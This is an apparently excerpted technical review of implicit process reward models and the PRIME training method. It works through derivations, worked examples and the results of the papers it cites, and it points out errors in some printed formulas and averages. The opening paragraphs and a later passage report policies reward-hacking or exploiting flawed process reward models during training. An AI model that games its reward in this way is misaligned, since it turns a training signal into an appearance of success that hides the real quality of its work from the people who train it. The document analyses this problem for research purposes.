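Gadetsky and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2026 with PURE's code and a different PRM, also trained on the human labels in PRM800K. Training of Qwen2.5-Math-7B collapsed in fewer than 50 updates despite the use of the minimum, and they could not report a score for that model with this PRM, with or without checked answers. PURE's stability therefore seems to depend heavily on which reward model it uses.

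Gadetsky and colleagues' own PRM was more resistant to reward hacking, although it was trained without step labels or known answers. They inserted "correct" and "incorrect" marks between the steps of several solutions at once and measured the probability a language model assigned to each arrangement of marks. The PRM then learned to predict the most plausible position of the first error. Both Qwen2.5-Math models completed training on its scores with no sign of reward hacking, and the 1.5-billion-parameter model finished about 4 points ahead of the same model trained on checked answers. The general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B eventually exploited the PRM. Better error detection can't explain the PRM's robustness, because it averages about 48 at finding errors on ProcessBench, compared with 57.5 for Cheng and colleagues' PRM. Gadetsky and colleagues investigated the cause but could not fully identify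 it.

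## The implicit process reward model: step scores from outcome labels

Labelling each step of a solution is expensive, but labelling the whole solution only requires checking its final answer. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels*, proposed a way to get step scores from whole-solution labels. They train a language model to tell right solutions from wrong ones, then score each token by comparing the probability the trained model gives it with the probability the same model gave it before training. They call the result an *implicit* process reward model (PRM) because nobody trained it to score steps. The mathematics does less than the paper suggests to show that these scores measure the quality of the steps.

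### A reward made from two probabilities

An outcome reward model usually has an extra output layer that produces its score. An implicit PRM has no such layer. Training starts from two copies of one language model: the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, which stays frozen, and $\pi_\phi$, which changes. The reward for a response $y$ to a problem $x$ is

$$r_\phi(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi_\phi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)},$$

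where $\beta$ is a positive constant and the logarithm is natural. The reward starts at zero for every response. It becomes positive if training makes the response more likely and negative if training makes it less likely.

Each training response has a label $\ell$, which is 1 if its final answer is right and 0 otherwise. One way to train the model is to treat the reward as the input to an ordinary yes-or-no classifier and minimize the cross-entropy loss

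$$\mathcal L=-\,\ell\,\log\sigma(r_\phi)-(1-\ell)\,\log\big(1-\sigma(r_\phi)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

An alternative is the DPO loss, which requires a correct response $y_w$ and an incorrect response $y_l$ to the same problem. The loss is $-\log\sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w)-r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)$, so it depends only on the difference between the two rewards.

Neither loss refers to individual steps. The cross-entropy update raises the log-probability of every token in a correct solution with the same weight, $\beta(1-\sigma(r_\phi))$, and lowers that of every token in an incorrect one with weight $\beta\,\sigma(r_\phi)$. This is much like the outcome-only credit assignment in GRPO and RLOO, so the model can learn to prefer one step to another only by seeing many solutions.

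### DPO and the Q-function

The log-ratio reward comes from *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), the paper that introduced DPO. Its starting point is the usual training objective with a penalty for drifting from the reference model. The penalty is $\beta$ times the *KL divergence*, which is the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over the policy's own responses. For any reward $r$, the best policy under this objective is

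$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta},$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to one. Solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x).$$

Every reward is therefore a log-ratio plus a constant that depends only on the problem. Adding the same constant to the rewards of all responses to a problem doesn't change how the responses rank or which policy is best. A training method that only compares responses to the same problem can drop the constant and use the log-ratio as the reward.

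This derivation treats the whole response as one action. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, extended it to individual tokens. In reinforcement learning, a *Q-function* gives the total reward to expect after taking a particular action in a particular state. If the action is a token and nothing earns a reward before the end, its Q-value is simply the value of the prefix it creates. Rafailov and colleagues showed that the best policy under the penalized objective then satisfies

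$$\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t\mid s_t)}=V^*(s_{t+1})-V^*(s_t),$$

where $V^*$ is the best achievable value once the penalty is included, and equals the reward itself when the response is complete. The left side is the penalty for favouring the token, and the right side is what the token gains. At the optimum the two balance, so the log-ratio of a token is its advantage, measured with these penalized values.

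To illustrate the result, Rafailov and colleagues trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model with DPO on comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts. They then introduced two errors into a correct summary of a post about a job offer, changing the salary from $38,000 to $250,000 and the position from entry-level to management. The token rewards changed at both errors and stayed about the same elsewhere. This hand-made example shows that credit assignment can happen, but not how often it does.

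They also used the token probabilities to search for better summaries, keeping the five most promising partial summaries at each step. This raised the model's win rate against the human-preferred summaries, as judged by GPT-4, by 10 to 15%. Keeping more than five made the summaries much longer and lowered the win rate, which they took as a sign that the search was exploiting errors in the learned reward.

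Yuan and colleagues noticed that the token-level result holds for any loss that uses the log-ratio as its reward, not just the DPO loss. Cross-entropy is one such loss, and it doesn't need paired responses.

### Why a prefix score is a soft value

As a difference of log-probabilities, the reward is a sum with one term per token. Stopping the sum after $t$ tokens gives the *prefix score*:

$$q_t=\sum_{i=1}^{t}\beta\log\frac{\pi_\phi(y_i\mid x,y_{<i})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i\mid x,y_{<i})}.$$

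The claim is that this number, computed from the prefix alone, equals an average over every way the reference model could finish the response:

$$q_t=\beta\log\,\mathbb E_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x,\,y_{\le t})}\Big[e^{r_\phi(x,y)/\beta}\Big].$$

The right-hand side is the *soft value* of the prefix. To prove the claim, start from the definition of the reward, which makes $e^{r_\phi/\beta}$ a ratio of two probabilities. Split the ratio after token $t$:

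$$e^{r_\phi(x,y)/\beta}=\frac{\pi_\phi(y_{\le t}\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{\le t}\mid x)}\cdot\frac{\pi_\phi(y_{>t}\mid x,y_{\le t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{>t}\mid x,y_{\le t})}.$$

The first factor is $e^{q_t/\beta}$ and is the same for every continuation. Averaging the second factor over the reference model's continuations gives

$$\sum_{y_{>t}}\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{>t}\mid x,y_{\le t})\,\frac{\pi_\phi(y_{>t}\mid x,y_{\le t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{>t}\mid x,y_{\le t})}=\sum_{y_{>t}}\pi_\phi(y_{>t}\mid x,y_{\le t})=1.$$

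The whole average is therefore $e^{q_t/\beta}$, and taking the logarithm and multiplying by $\beta$ proves the claim. The proof assumes only that responses end and that the reference model gives nonzero probability to every response the trained model can generate. Yuan and colleagues prove the same result by induction, working backward from the last token.

The reward for a single token is the change in the prefix score:

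$$q_t-q_{t-1}=\beta\log\frac{\pi_\phi(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}.$$

Yuan and colleagues' paper has an extra term here, the log-ratio of the previous token, which doesn't follow from their definitions. *MT-RewardTree* (Feng, Ren and colleagues, 2025) and *Unleashing Implicit Rewards* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) later restate the formula with the single log-ratio. A step's reward is the sum of its tokens' rewards.

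A soft value is an average that gives extra weight to high rewards. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (2025) also writes it as the maximum, over all policies, of the expected reward from the prefix minus $\beta$ times the policy's KL divergence from the reference model. In the running example, the reference model solves the problem 35% of the time. With the outcome as the reward and $\beta=1$, the best policy would solve it 59% of the time and have a KL penalty of 0.12. The soft value of the bare problem is therefore 0.47, compared with an ordinary value of 0.35.

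The formula can average over whole continuations at once because transitions in text generation are deterministic. *Q♯* (2025) shows that this determinism removes the need to compute soft values recursively, one step at a time.

### An identity that holds for any two models

The proof doesn't depend on training, labels or right answers, so the identity holds for a trained model, a half-trained one, or two unrelated language models. Similarly, a language model is always the optimal soft Q-function for some reward, as Rafailov and colleagues observe, but that reward may be useless.

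Suppose $\pi_\phi$ starts a response with step A with probability 0.10 and step B with probability 0.90. The reference model uses probabilities 0.25 and 0.75, and the two models are otherwise identical. At $\beta=1$, every response that starts with A has a reward of $\log(0.10/0.25)=-0.92$, and every response that starts with B has a reward of +0.18. The prefix score after A is also −0.92, which is the exact soft value of those rewards. The identity therefore holds even though the model gives the wrong step, B, the higher score.

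Yuan and colleagues describe the prefix score as an exact expectation of the outcome reward, which is true only if "outcome reward" means $r_\phi$, the model's own score for the finished response, and "expectation" includes an exponentially weighted average. The identity guarantees that the model's step scores are consistent with its whole-response scores, but the accuracy of the whole-response scores depends on the training data and how well the model generalizes from it.

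The continuations in the average also come from the reference model. In reinforcement learning, the useful quantity is the current policy's chance of success from a prefix, which VinePPO estimates directly. If the policy has learned to reach correct answers after opening with B, an implicit PRM trained on the old policy's solutions will still penalize B. PRIME tries to prevent this mismatch by training the policy and the reward model together.

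*Entropy-Regularized Process Reward Model* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) shows that the same number can also be computed from the optimal policy's continuations, with the signs reversed, as $-\beta\log\mathbb E[e^{-r/\beta}]$. This version is pessimistic because it gives bad outcomes extra weight. In the example at $\beta=1$, the soft value of 0.47 is above the reference model's success rate of 35% and below the optimal policy's 59%. A fixed soft value can therefore overstate a policy's success rate early in training and understate it later.

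### How β changes the credit

Suppose now that training has worked, so that the model's reward for each response equals the outcome, 1 or 0, up to a constant for the problem. If the reference model succeeds from a prefix with probability $V$, the soft value has a closed form:

$$\beta\log\big(1-V+V\,e^{1/\beta}\big).$$

The constant lowers every prefix score equally, so it doesn't affect the credit for a step. As $\beta$ grows, the soft value approaches $V$, and the credits approach the true advantages. As $\beta$ shrinks towards zero, the soft value approaches the best outcome that any continuation can reach. *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization* (2026) proves the corresponding limit for general problems of this type. The table gives the credit for each step of the running example.

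| Step | Very large β (true advantage) | β = 1 | β = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | +0.45 | +0.39 | +0.041 |
| B | −0.15 | −0.18 | −0.028 |
| Filler | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Rest after A, right answer | +0.20 | +0.14 | +0.011 |
| Rest after A, wrong answer | −0.80 | −0.86 | −0.989 |
| Rest after B, right answer | +0.80 | +0.70 | +0.080 |
| Rest after B, wrong answer | −0.20 | −0.30 | −0.920 |

The signs are right at every setting, and the filler gets exactly zero. But at $\beta=0.05$, the value Yuan and colleagues used, the credit for choosing A over B is tiny compared with the penalty for a wrong ending. A right answer is still possible after B, so the soft value there is 0.92, only slightly lower than the 0.99 after A. Multiplying all the rewards by 20 would increase both A's credit and the final penalty.

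When $\beta$ is this small, the credit for a step is nearly $\beta$ times the logarithm of the ratio of the success rate after the step to the success rate before it. A step that raises the success rate from 1% to 2% earns 0.035, and so does one that raises it from 40% to 80%, although the true advantages are 0.01 and 0.40. Scoring steps this way might help on hard problems, where every early improvement is small, but the policy gradient uses a different signal.

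Yuan and colleagues also prove that the prefix score always lies between the mean and the maximum reward of the possible continuations, which correspond to Math-Shepherd's soft and hard labels respectively. They argue that hard labels are too high and soft labels too low on difficult problems, so a score in between could be more accurate than either. The argument is weak for two reasons. The bounds apply to the model's own rewards, while Math-Shepherd's labels come from checked answers. Also, at $\beta=0.05$ the score after B is 0.92, which is much closer to the maximum of 1 than to the mean of 0.20.

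Zhang and colleagues tested soft values without relying on a model's own rewards. They sampled 16 continuations from each step, checked the answers, and trained an ordinary PRM to predict the soft value computed from the results. The best settings were equivalent to a $\beta$ of 0.5 to 1 on MATH and about 0.07, close to a hard label, on the easier GSM8K. When the PRM was used to choose among 64 solutions from a stronger model on MATH, accuracy was 70.4%, compared with 68.8% for hard labels and 68.3% for soft labels. An average between the hard and soft labels therefore seems to help a little when it is computed from checked answers.

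These values of $\beta$ don't carry over directly to an implicit PRM, because the effect of $\beta$ depends on its size relative to the gap between the rewards of right and wrong solutions. Zhang and colleagues fixed that gap at 1, while an implicit PRM is trained to make it as large as possible.

### A ceiling on the reward for right answers

Setting $t=0$ in the identity gives a condition that the rewards must satisfy on every problem:

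$$\mathbb E_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)}\big[e^{r_\phi(x,y)/\beta}\big]=1.$$

This only restates that the trained model's probabilities sum to one, but it limits how high right solutions can score. Let $p$ be the reference model's success rate on the problem. Wrong solutions contribute at least zero to the average, so right solutions contribute at most 1. Since they make up a fraction $p$ of the responses, the average of $e^{r_\phi/\beta}$ over right solutions is at most $1/p$. The average of a logarithm is never more than the logarithm of the average, which gives

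$$\mathbb E_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[r_\phi\mid\text{right}\big]\le\beta\log\frac1p.$$

In the running example with $\beta=0.05$, the average reward for right solutions is at most 0.052. The classifier turns a reward of 0.052 into a 51% probability that the solution is right. The average cross-entropy loss on right solutions therefore can't fall below 0.667, compared with 0.693 for predicting 50% every time. On a problem that the reference model solves only 2% of the time, the maximum average reward is 0.196.

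The scores of wrong solutions have no corresponding lower bound, because a model can assign a response an arbitrarily low probability. A good implicit PRM can therefore still rank solutions well by scoring correct ones slightly above zero and wrong ones far below it.

The ceiling also shows what cross-entropy training would produce with unlimited data and a flexible enough model. The lowest possible loss gives every wrong solution a probability of zero and every right solution a reward of exactly $\beta\log(1/p)$. The only model that does this is the reference model conditioned on success, which writes right solutions in the same proportions as before and never writes a wrong one. By Bayes' rule, its prefix scores are

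$$q_t=\beta\log\frac{V(s_{t+1})}{V(s_1)},$$

where $s_{t+1}$ is the prefix after $t$ tokens, $s_1$ is the bare problem and $V$ is the reference model's true success rate. In the running example at $\beta=0.05$, the conditioned model gives A a credit of +0.041 and B a credit of −0.028, the same as in the table. This is the best theoretical case for the method. Outcome labels alone really could reveal how the success rate changes at each token, on a logarithmic scale.

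The DPO loss doesn't have this property. It reaches its minimum whenever wrong solutions have zero probability, no matter how the model divides probability among the right ones, so even unlimited data would not determine how often the model should open with A.

Rewards for the training solutions can exceed the ceiling because real training data is very limited. The ceiling applies to the average reward over all right solutions the reference model could write, and eight sampled responses are a negligible share of them. If the reference model gave a solution a probability of $e^{-100}$, the trained model could raise its reward as high as 5 at $\beta=0.05$, making the classifier 99% confident that the solution was right. Training loss can therefore approach zero while the rewards for new right solutions from the reference model still average no more than 0.052. The ceiling also doesn't apply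 to solutions from a different model, because the average is over the reference model's own responses.

A related result explains why the average reward of preferred responses can fall during DPO even as the gap between preferred and rejected responses widens, which had puzzled people who train with it. Rafailov and colleagues show that the average reward over the reference model's responses is minus $\beta$ times a KL divergence, so it can never be positive. In the notation above, this corresponds to $p=1$ and a ceiling of zero. Developers often fine-tune the reference model on the preferred responses first, so its typical output resembles them and their average reward has to fall during DPO.

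For the cross-entropy loss, the ceiling means that the dividing line between right and wrong, at a reward of zero, is in an awkward place. Jung, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Binary Classifier Optimization for Large Language Model Alignment*, move the line to halfway between the average rewards of good and bad responses. They first prove that the cross-entropy loss on a pair is always larger than the DPO loss. For any two numbers $a$ and $b$,

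$$(1+e^{-a})(1+e^{-b})=1+e^{-(a+b)}+e^{-a}+e^{-b}>1+e^{-(a+b)}.$$

Setting $a=r_\phi(x,y_w)$ and $b=-r_\phi(x,y_l)$ and taking logarithms gives the result. Reducing the cross-entropy loss therefore also reduces an upper bound on the DPO loss, and shifting the line tightens that bound. In their tests on two preference datasets, plain cross-entropy did worse than DPO, while the shifted version performed about as well. Their shift is a single running average for the whole dataset, so it only partly replaces the per-problem constant that DPO cancels exactly.

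### Choosing among several solutions

Yuan and colleagues tested implicit PRMs by using them to pick the best of 4, 16 or 64 finished solutions to each of 500 MATH problems. They ranked the solutions by their lowest step reward. The solutions came from three models of different strength: a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model and the 8- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1. The PRMs' training data contained 33,000 mathematics problems, each with eight solutions written by Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and labelled by whether the final answer was correct. The same Llama model was both the reference model and the starting point for the PRM.

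The researchers also retrained two earlier methods, Math-Shepherd and AutoPSV, on the same problems and solutions. AutoPSV trains a model to predict success after each step, then uses those predictions to label the steps. The table gives the average over nine combinations of the model that generated the solutions and the number of candidates.

| How the answer was chosen | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
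| A single solution, no choice | 39.1% |
| AutoPSV | 45.7% |
| Untrained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, by its own probabilities | 45.8% |
| Math-Shepherd, retrained | 47.8% |
| Implicit PRM, KTO loss | 45.7% |
| Implicit PRM, cross-entropy loss | 48.4% |
| Implicit PRM, NCA loss | 49.4% |
| Implicit PRM, DPO loss | 50.4% |

KTO and NCA are two other losses that use the log-ratio as a reward. The best publicly released reward model tested averaged 49.1%, though it was trained on different data.

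The DPO version beat Math-Shepherd by 2.6 points, but the cross-entropy version led by only 0.6. A single accuracy on 500 problems has a standard error of about 2 points, and all nine combinations use the same problems, so the smaller lead is weak evidence. That lead also depends on which model wrote the solutions. With the 70-billion-parameter model's solutions, the cross-entropy version's accuracy fell from 70.6% with 4 candidates to 67.2% with 64, below Math-Shepherd's 68.8%, while the DPO version stayed between 71% and 72%. A larger set of candidates is more likely to include a wrong solution that the scorer overrates.

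The cross-entropy version did poorly partly because its data was unbalanced. Its average rose to 49.0% when each problem had equal numbers of right and wrong solutions. It also benefited most from voting, which combines the scores of solutions with the same answer. It did worse than a simple majority vote until voting was added, which made it the best of the four versions. It could also learn from a single solution per problem, which the DPO loss cannot do because it needs pairs.

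Without any reward training, choosing the solution whose least likely step had the highest probability raised accuracy by 6.7 points over a single attempt. Training with the DPO loss added another 4.6 points, so more than half of the implicit PRM's total gain was available before the model had seen any outcome labels. The model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, had already learned from human preferences, and Yuan and colleagues suggest that it could tell good steps from bad ones before this training.

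They also tried leaving the reference model out of training and scoring, so that the reward was just $\beta$ times the log-probability. The average was 50.3%, practically unchanged. They note that the identity still holds if the reference model is taken to give every token the same probability. But the continuations in the soft value are then random tokens, which would almost never reach a right answer. If accuracy doesn't suffer when the soft value becomes meaningless, the soft value probably isn't what makes the method good at choosing solutions.

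The ranking rule supports the same conclusion. In the running example at $\beta=0.05$, the lowest step reward is 0 or −0.03 for a right solution and −0.92 or lower for a wrong one, and nearly all of the difference comes from the last step. A model that could detect wrong answers but could not assess the steps before them would do just as well on this test.

### Compute and step labels

The reduction in compute is much clearer than the gain in accuracy. Collecting the data and training the PRM took 38.8 times as much compute for Math-Shepherd as for the implicit PRM with the cross-entropy loss. Almost all the difference comes from Math-Shepherd's continuations.

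Scoring is slower than with an ordinary PRM because both the trained model and the reference model have to process each solution. Generating the Mistral model's solutions and choosing among them took 50% longer overall. For the 70-billion-parameter model, the increase was only 10%, because generating the solutions took up most of the time. Leaving out the reference model would remove this extra work.

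Yuan and colleagues expected step labels to improve the implicit PRM further, so they trained the DPO version again, this time on Math-Shepherd's step labels. Its average score fell from 50.4% to 50.1%. (The paper prints 49.3% and 49.2%, but its nine individual scores average to the higher figures.) Yuan and colleagues warn against concluding that step labels are useless, because sampled labels are noisy and a better training method might have used them more effectively. The test could also have missed a benefit, because it measured how well the model chooses answers, which is a poor measure of how well it finds errors.

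More data of the same kind helped, and adding solutions per problem helped more than adding problems. Adding general conversations and programming tasks brought no gain. Removing solutions that largely repeated others lowered the average to 48.2%, about as expected with less data.

### Better at judging, worse at solving

An implicit PRM is still a language model, so it can also write solutions. Yuan and colleagues gave each trained model the 500 MATH problems to solve by itself.

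| Model | Accuracy when solving problems | Average accuracy when choosing solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 45.2% | 45.8% |
| After KTO | 46.6% | 45.7% |
| After NCA | 35.6% | 49.4% |
| After cross-entropy | 28.6% | 48.4% |
| After DPO | 25.8% | 50.4% |

The model that was best at scoring responses became the worst at solving problems. Yuan and colleagues treat this as an unexpected trade-off between the two abilities, but it also bears on the theory. If the rewards had equalled the outcomes for all of the reference model's responses, the trained model at $\beta=0.05$ would have solved almost perfectly any problem that the reference model sometimes got right. Its probabilities are the reference model's multiplied by $e^{r_\phi/\beta}$, so a difference of 1 in the reward multiplies the odds of a right answer by $e^{20}$, nearly half a billion. The fall in problem-solving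 accuracy from 45% to 26% therefore means that the rewards were badly wrong on a large share of the responses the model could write.

This is compatible with choosing solutions well. Training lowers the probability of the wrong solutions in the data, and much of that probability can move to text that no training example labelled as wrong. Such text rarely comes up when other models write the candidates, so the errors stay hidden. They would matter more for a policy trained on these rewards, because it could move towards whatever scored well.

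Feng and colleagues tested token rewards more directly, using machine translation. They took pairs of possible next words after the same partial translation and decided which was better by completing each one three times and scoring the results with an automatic quality measure. A 3-billion-parameter implicit PRM trained with DPO on pairs of whole translations gave the better word the higher reward 57.4% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Training on pairs that shared a beginning and split at one chosen word raised this to 66.0%. Some improvement was likely because those training pairs resembled the test, but the 57.4% result shows that the model had learned little about single tokens from whole-response labels. Gao and colleagues attribute such weaknesses to a mismatch between training, which constrains only the total reward, and use, which depends on its parts. *Why is Your Language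 Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) examines why log-ratio rewards generalize poorly.

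## PRIME: training the reward model alongside the policy

A policy's writing changes during training, so an implicit PRM trained once on old solutions soon has to score text unlike its training data. PRIME, introduced in *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2025), retrains the PRM on every new batch of the policy's own rollouts. This needs no extra labels, because the training program has to check the answers anyway. In the paper's experiments, PRIME learned faster than outcome-only training and reached higher accuracy, but it is much less clear that better credit for individual steps was the reason.

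### One training iteration

For the main experiment, the researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 230,000 responses from a larger Llama model, then used copies of the fine-tuned model as the policy, the PRM and the reference model. Each iteration has seven steps.

1. The policy writes four responses to each of 256 problems.
2. A program checks them. A mathematics response earns 1 or 0, and a computer program earns the fraction of tests it passes.
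3. A filter drops problems that are too easy or too hard. The released code keeps success rates between 20% and 80%, so a mathematics problem stays if one, two or three of the four answers are right.
4. The PRM and the reference model both process the remaining responses. The log-ratio of their probabilities, multiplied by $\beta=0.05$, gives each token its reward.
5. The PRM trains on the same responses, using the cross-entropy loss and the outcome labels.
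6. The training program computes one credit from the token rewards and another from the outcomes, and adds them.
7. The policy trains on the total with PPO's clipped objective, without a critic or a penalty for drifting from the reference model.

In the first iteration the PRM and the reference model are still identical, so every token reward is zero and the policy's update is ordinary RLOO. In later iterations, the PRM scores the tokens before its update in step 5. Cui and colleagues also tried scoring the tokens again after the update. This made the PRM more accurate on the batch but hardly changed the policy's training rewards.

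The PRM's training loss and size made little difference. After 96 steps, the average score on five mathematics benchmarks was 32.4% with the DPO loss and 32.3% with cross-entropy. With a 7-billion-parameter policy, PRMs of 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters led to averages of 32.0%, 32.6% and 31.8%. The filter mattered more, and made the training reward much less erratic in a test with outcome rewards only.

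### What the token rewards add up to

Let $r_{i,t}$ be the reward for token $t$ of response $i$, $T_i$ the number of tokens in that response, and $G$ the number of responses to the problem. Without discounting, PRIME's advantage is

$$\hat A_{i,t}=\sum_{s=t}^{T_i}\big(r_{i,s}-b_i\big)+R_i-\frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j\neq i}R_j,\qquad b_i=\frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j\neq i}\frac{r_\phi(x,y_j)}{T_j}.$$

The last two terms of the advantage are RLOO. The first sums the rewards of the present and later tokens, after subtracting from each one the average token reward $b_i$ of the other responses. (The paper's printed formula leaves out the division by $T_j$, but its text describes an average, and its GRPO version includes the division.)

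A token's reward is the change in the prefix score, so the sum telescopes:

$$\sum_{s=t}^{T_i}\big(r_{i,s}-b_i\big)=r_\phi(x,y_i)-q_{i,t-1}-(T_i-t+1)\,b_i.$$

The first term on the right is the PRM's score for the whole response, which is the same for every token. The second term, the PRM's score for the prefix before token $t$, is a valid baseline, so it affects only the noise in the update. If we ignore the last term, PRIME's expected update is the same as that of outcome-only training with reward $R+r_\phi(x,y)$. The token rewards therefore act as a second outcome reward from a learned scorer.

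The effect of this second reward on the policy follows from the definition of $r_\phi$. Its average over the policy's responses is

$$\mathbb E_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big]=\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_\phi).$$

PRIME thus rewards the policy for moving away from the reference model, which the usual KL penalty discourages, and penalizes it for moving away from the PRM. Since the PRM is trained to raise the probability of correct solutions, following it should help, as long as it has learned what makes a solution correct.

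Little finer credit remains in the running example. Suppose the PRM has learned the outcomes perfectly at $\beta=0.05$, up to a per-problem constant. The PRM's token rewards then favour A over B, +0.041 to −0.028, but PRIME also adds all later rewards to the first step's credit. The table assumes three steps of equal length and uses exact averages for the baselines.

| Rollout | True advantage of first step | RLOO credit for every step | PRIME credit for first step | For filler | For the rest |
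|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, right answer | +0.45 | +0.65 | +1.30 | +1.06 | +0.86 |
| A, wrong answer | +0.45 | −0.35 | −0.70 | −0.94 | −1.14 |
| B, right answer | −0.15 | +0.65 | +1.30 | +1.13 | +0.93 |
| B, wrong answer | −0.15 | −0.35 | −0.70 | −0.87 | −1.07 |

The first step gets exactly twice its RLOO credit. PRIME still penalizes A when a later mistake makes the answer wrong, and still reinforces B when the answer is right by luck. VinePPO avoids both errors. The noise scale is 8.2, the same as for outcome-only credit, because doubling both the signal and its noise leaves their ratio unchanged. Doubling the gradient should not speed up learning much either, because the AdamW optimizer divides each update by the recent size of the gradient.

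A perfect PRM would therefore bring almost no benefit here, and any gain must come from differences between a real PRM's scores and the outcomes. A real PRM learns from many problems at once, so if steps like B usually fail on other problems, it may score a lucky solution that opens with B lower than a sound one that opens with A. Training on the sum of the two rewards would then favour A more than training on outcomes alone. This would be useful, but an ordinary outcome reward model that scored only whole responses could do it too.

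### A bonus for length

Unlike the prefix score, the term $(T_i-t+1)\,b_i$ is not a valid baseline, because it grows with the number of tokens still to come, which depends on what the policy writes next. Its expected effect is the same as adding $-b_i$ to the reward for every token. When the other responses have a negative average score, PRIME therefore rewards the policy for writing more.

In the example, the average whole-response score is −0.60. If the other responses have 600 tokens each, $b_i$ is about −0.001. A correct solution then gets a process credit of +0.65 at its first token if it has 600 tokens, and +0.95 if it has 900. A wrong solution gets −0.35 at 600 tokens and −0.05 at 900, so the extra length removes most of the penalty. A real PRM's average could have either sign, and when it is positive, shorter responses get the bonus.

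The same term undermines an argument that Cui and colleagues make about the cross-entropy loss. They recognize that the PRM will be off from the outcomes by a constant for each problem, but they expect this constant to cancel when PRIME compares responses. It would cancel if PRIME compared whole-response scores. But PRIME first spreads each score over the response's tokens, so the constant cancels at the first token only if the responses have equal lengths, and it doesn't cancel at later tokens.

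The GRPO version of PRIME also divides each token's reward by the standard deviation of the responses' average token rewards, which are small numbers. If all responses have $T$ tokens, this makes the process credit at the first token $T$ times as large as it would be if GRPO standardized the whole-response scores. With 600 tokens and a perfect PRM, that credit would be 600 times the outcome credit. PRIME's default version, which uses the RLOO baseline, does not do this division.

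Telescoping gives PRIME some protection against padding, because extra sentences cannot keep adding to the total unless the whole-response score also rises. The length term partly removes that protection.

### Why this is not reward shaping

Cui and colleagues also present the token rewards as *potential-based reward shaping*, a standard way to guide a learner without changing what it should ultimately learn. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, proved that one can add a reward to every transition without changing the optimal policy if that reward is a difference in potential:

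$$F(s_t,s_{t+1})=\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t).$$

Here $\Phi$ can be any function of the state, and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. They also proved that, without more knowledge of the task, other forms of added reward can make a worse policy optimal.

With $\gamma=1$ and the prefix score as the potential, $F$ is PRIME's token reward. Cui and colleagues conclude that the token rewards leave the optimal policy unchanged and only speed up learning. But for tasks that end, the theorem requires the final potential to be zero, or at least the same for every response. The added rewards sum to $\Phi(\text{end})-\Phi(\text{start})$ over a whole response. The starting potential depends only on the problem, so it can't change which response is best. PRIME's final potential is $r_\phi(x,y)$, which depends on the response and can therefore change which one is best.

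Suppose the PRM gives a wrong solution a score of 1.5 and a right one 0.05. Adding the outcome reward of 1 for the right solution makes the totals 1.5 and 1.05, so the policy gets a higher reward for the wrong solution. If the final potential were zero, the totals would be 0 and 1, apart from a shared constant. A score of 1.5 isn't extreme. At $\beta=0.05$, a 600-token response reaches it if the PRM makes each token about 5% more likely than the reference model does.

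Setting the final potential to zero would remove the whole-response score and leave $R-q_{t-1}$. This is outcome-only credit with the prefix score as a baseline. Cui and colleagues tested it as a separate method.

### Results against outcome-only training

Cui and colleagues compared PRIME with RLOO on seven benchmarks, five in mathematics and two in programming.

| Benchmark | Before training | RLOO, step 240 | PRIME, step 240 | PRIME, step 592 |
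|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 3.3% | 20.0% | 20.0% | 26.7% |
| AMC | 30.1% | 47.0% | 50.6% | 57.8% |
| MATH-500 | 66.2% | 73.2% | 78.2% | 79.2% |
| Minerva Math | 32.7% | 36.4% | 39.3% | 38.6% |
| OlympiadBench | 29.8% | 35.4% | 40.3% | 42.1% |
| LeetCode | 21.7% | 28.3% | 31.1% | 33.3% |
| LiveCodeBench | 17.8% | 26.7% | 27.5% | 28.6% |
| Average, as printed | 28.8% | 36.9% | 41.0% | 43.9% |

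PRIME leads RLOO by 4.1 points at step 240 in the printed averages. However, the seven RLOO scores in the table average 38.1%, not 36.9%, so either the average or one of the scores is wrong. If the scores are right, the lead is 2.9 points. PRIME's average was also nearly flat between step 80 (36.8%) and step 160 (36.5%) before rising by step 240, so a comparison at a single checkpoint is a rough guide.

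In a repeat test on the two smallest mathematics benchmarks, with 16 attempts per problem, PRIME again scored higher than RLOO, with 17.3% versus 15.4% on AIME and 49.2% versus 43.8% on AMC. PRIME also led by 3.7% in a run of 800 steps and by about 4.4% when the policy generated 16 responses per problem instead of four.

PRIME reached the same training reward as RLOO in 40% of the steps, which Cui and colleagues describe as 2.5 times the sample efficiency. Each PRIME step took 680 seconds, compared with 531 for RLOO, and nearly all of the extra time came from updating the PRM. These figures, from the paper's table, make each step 28% longer, although the paper's text gives 24%. PRIME therefore took about half as long as RLOO to reach the same reward.

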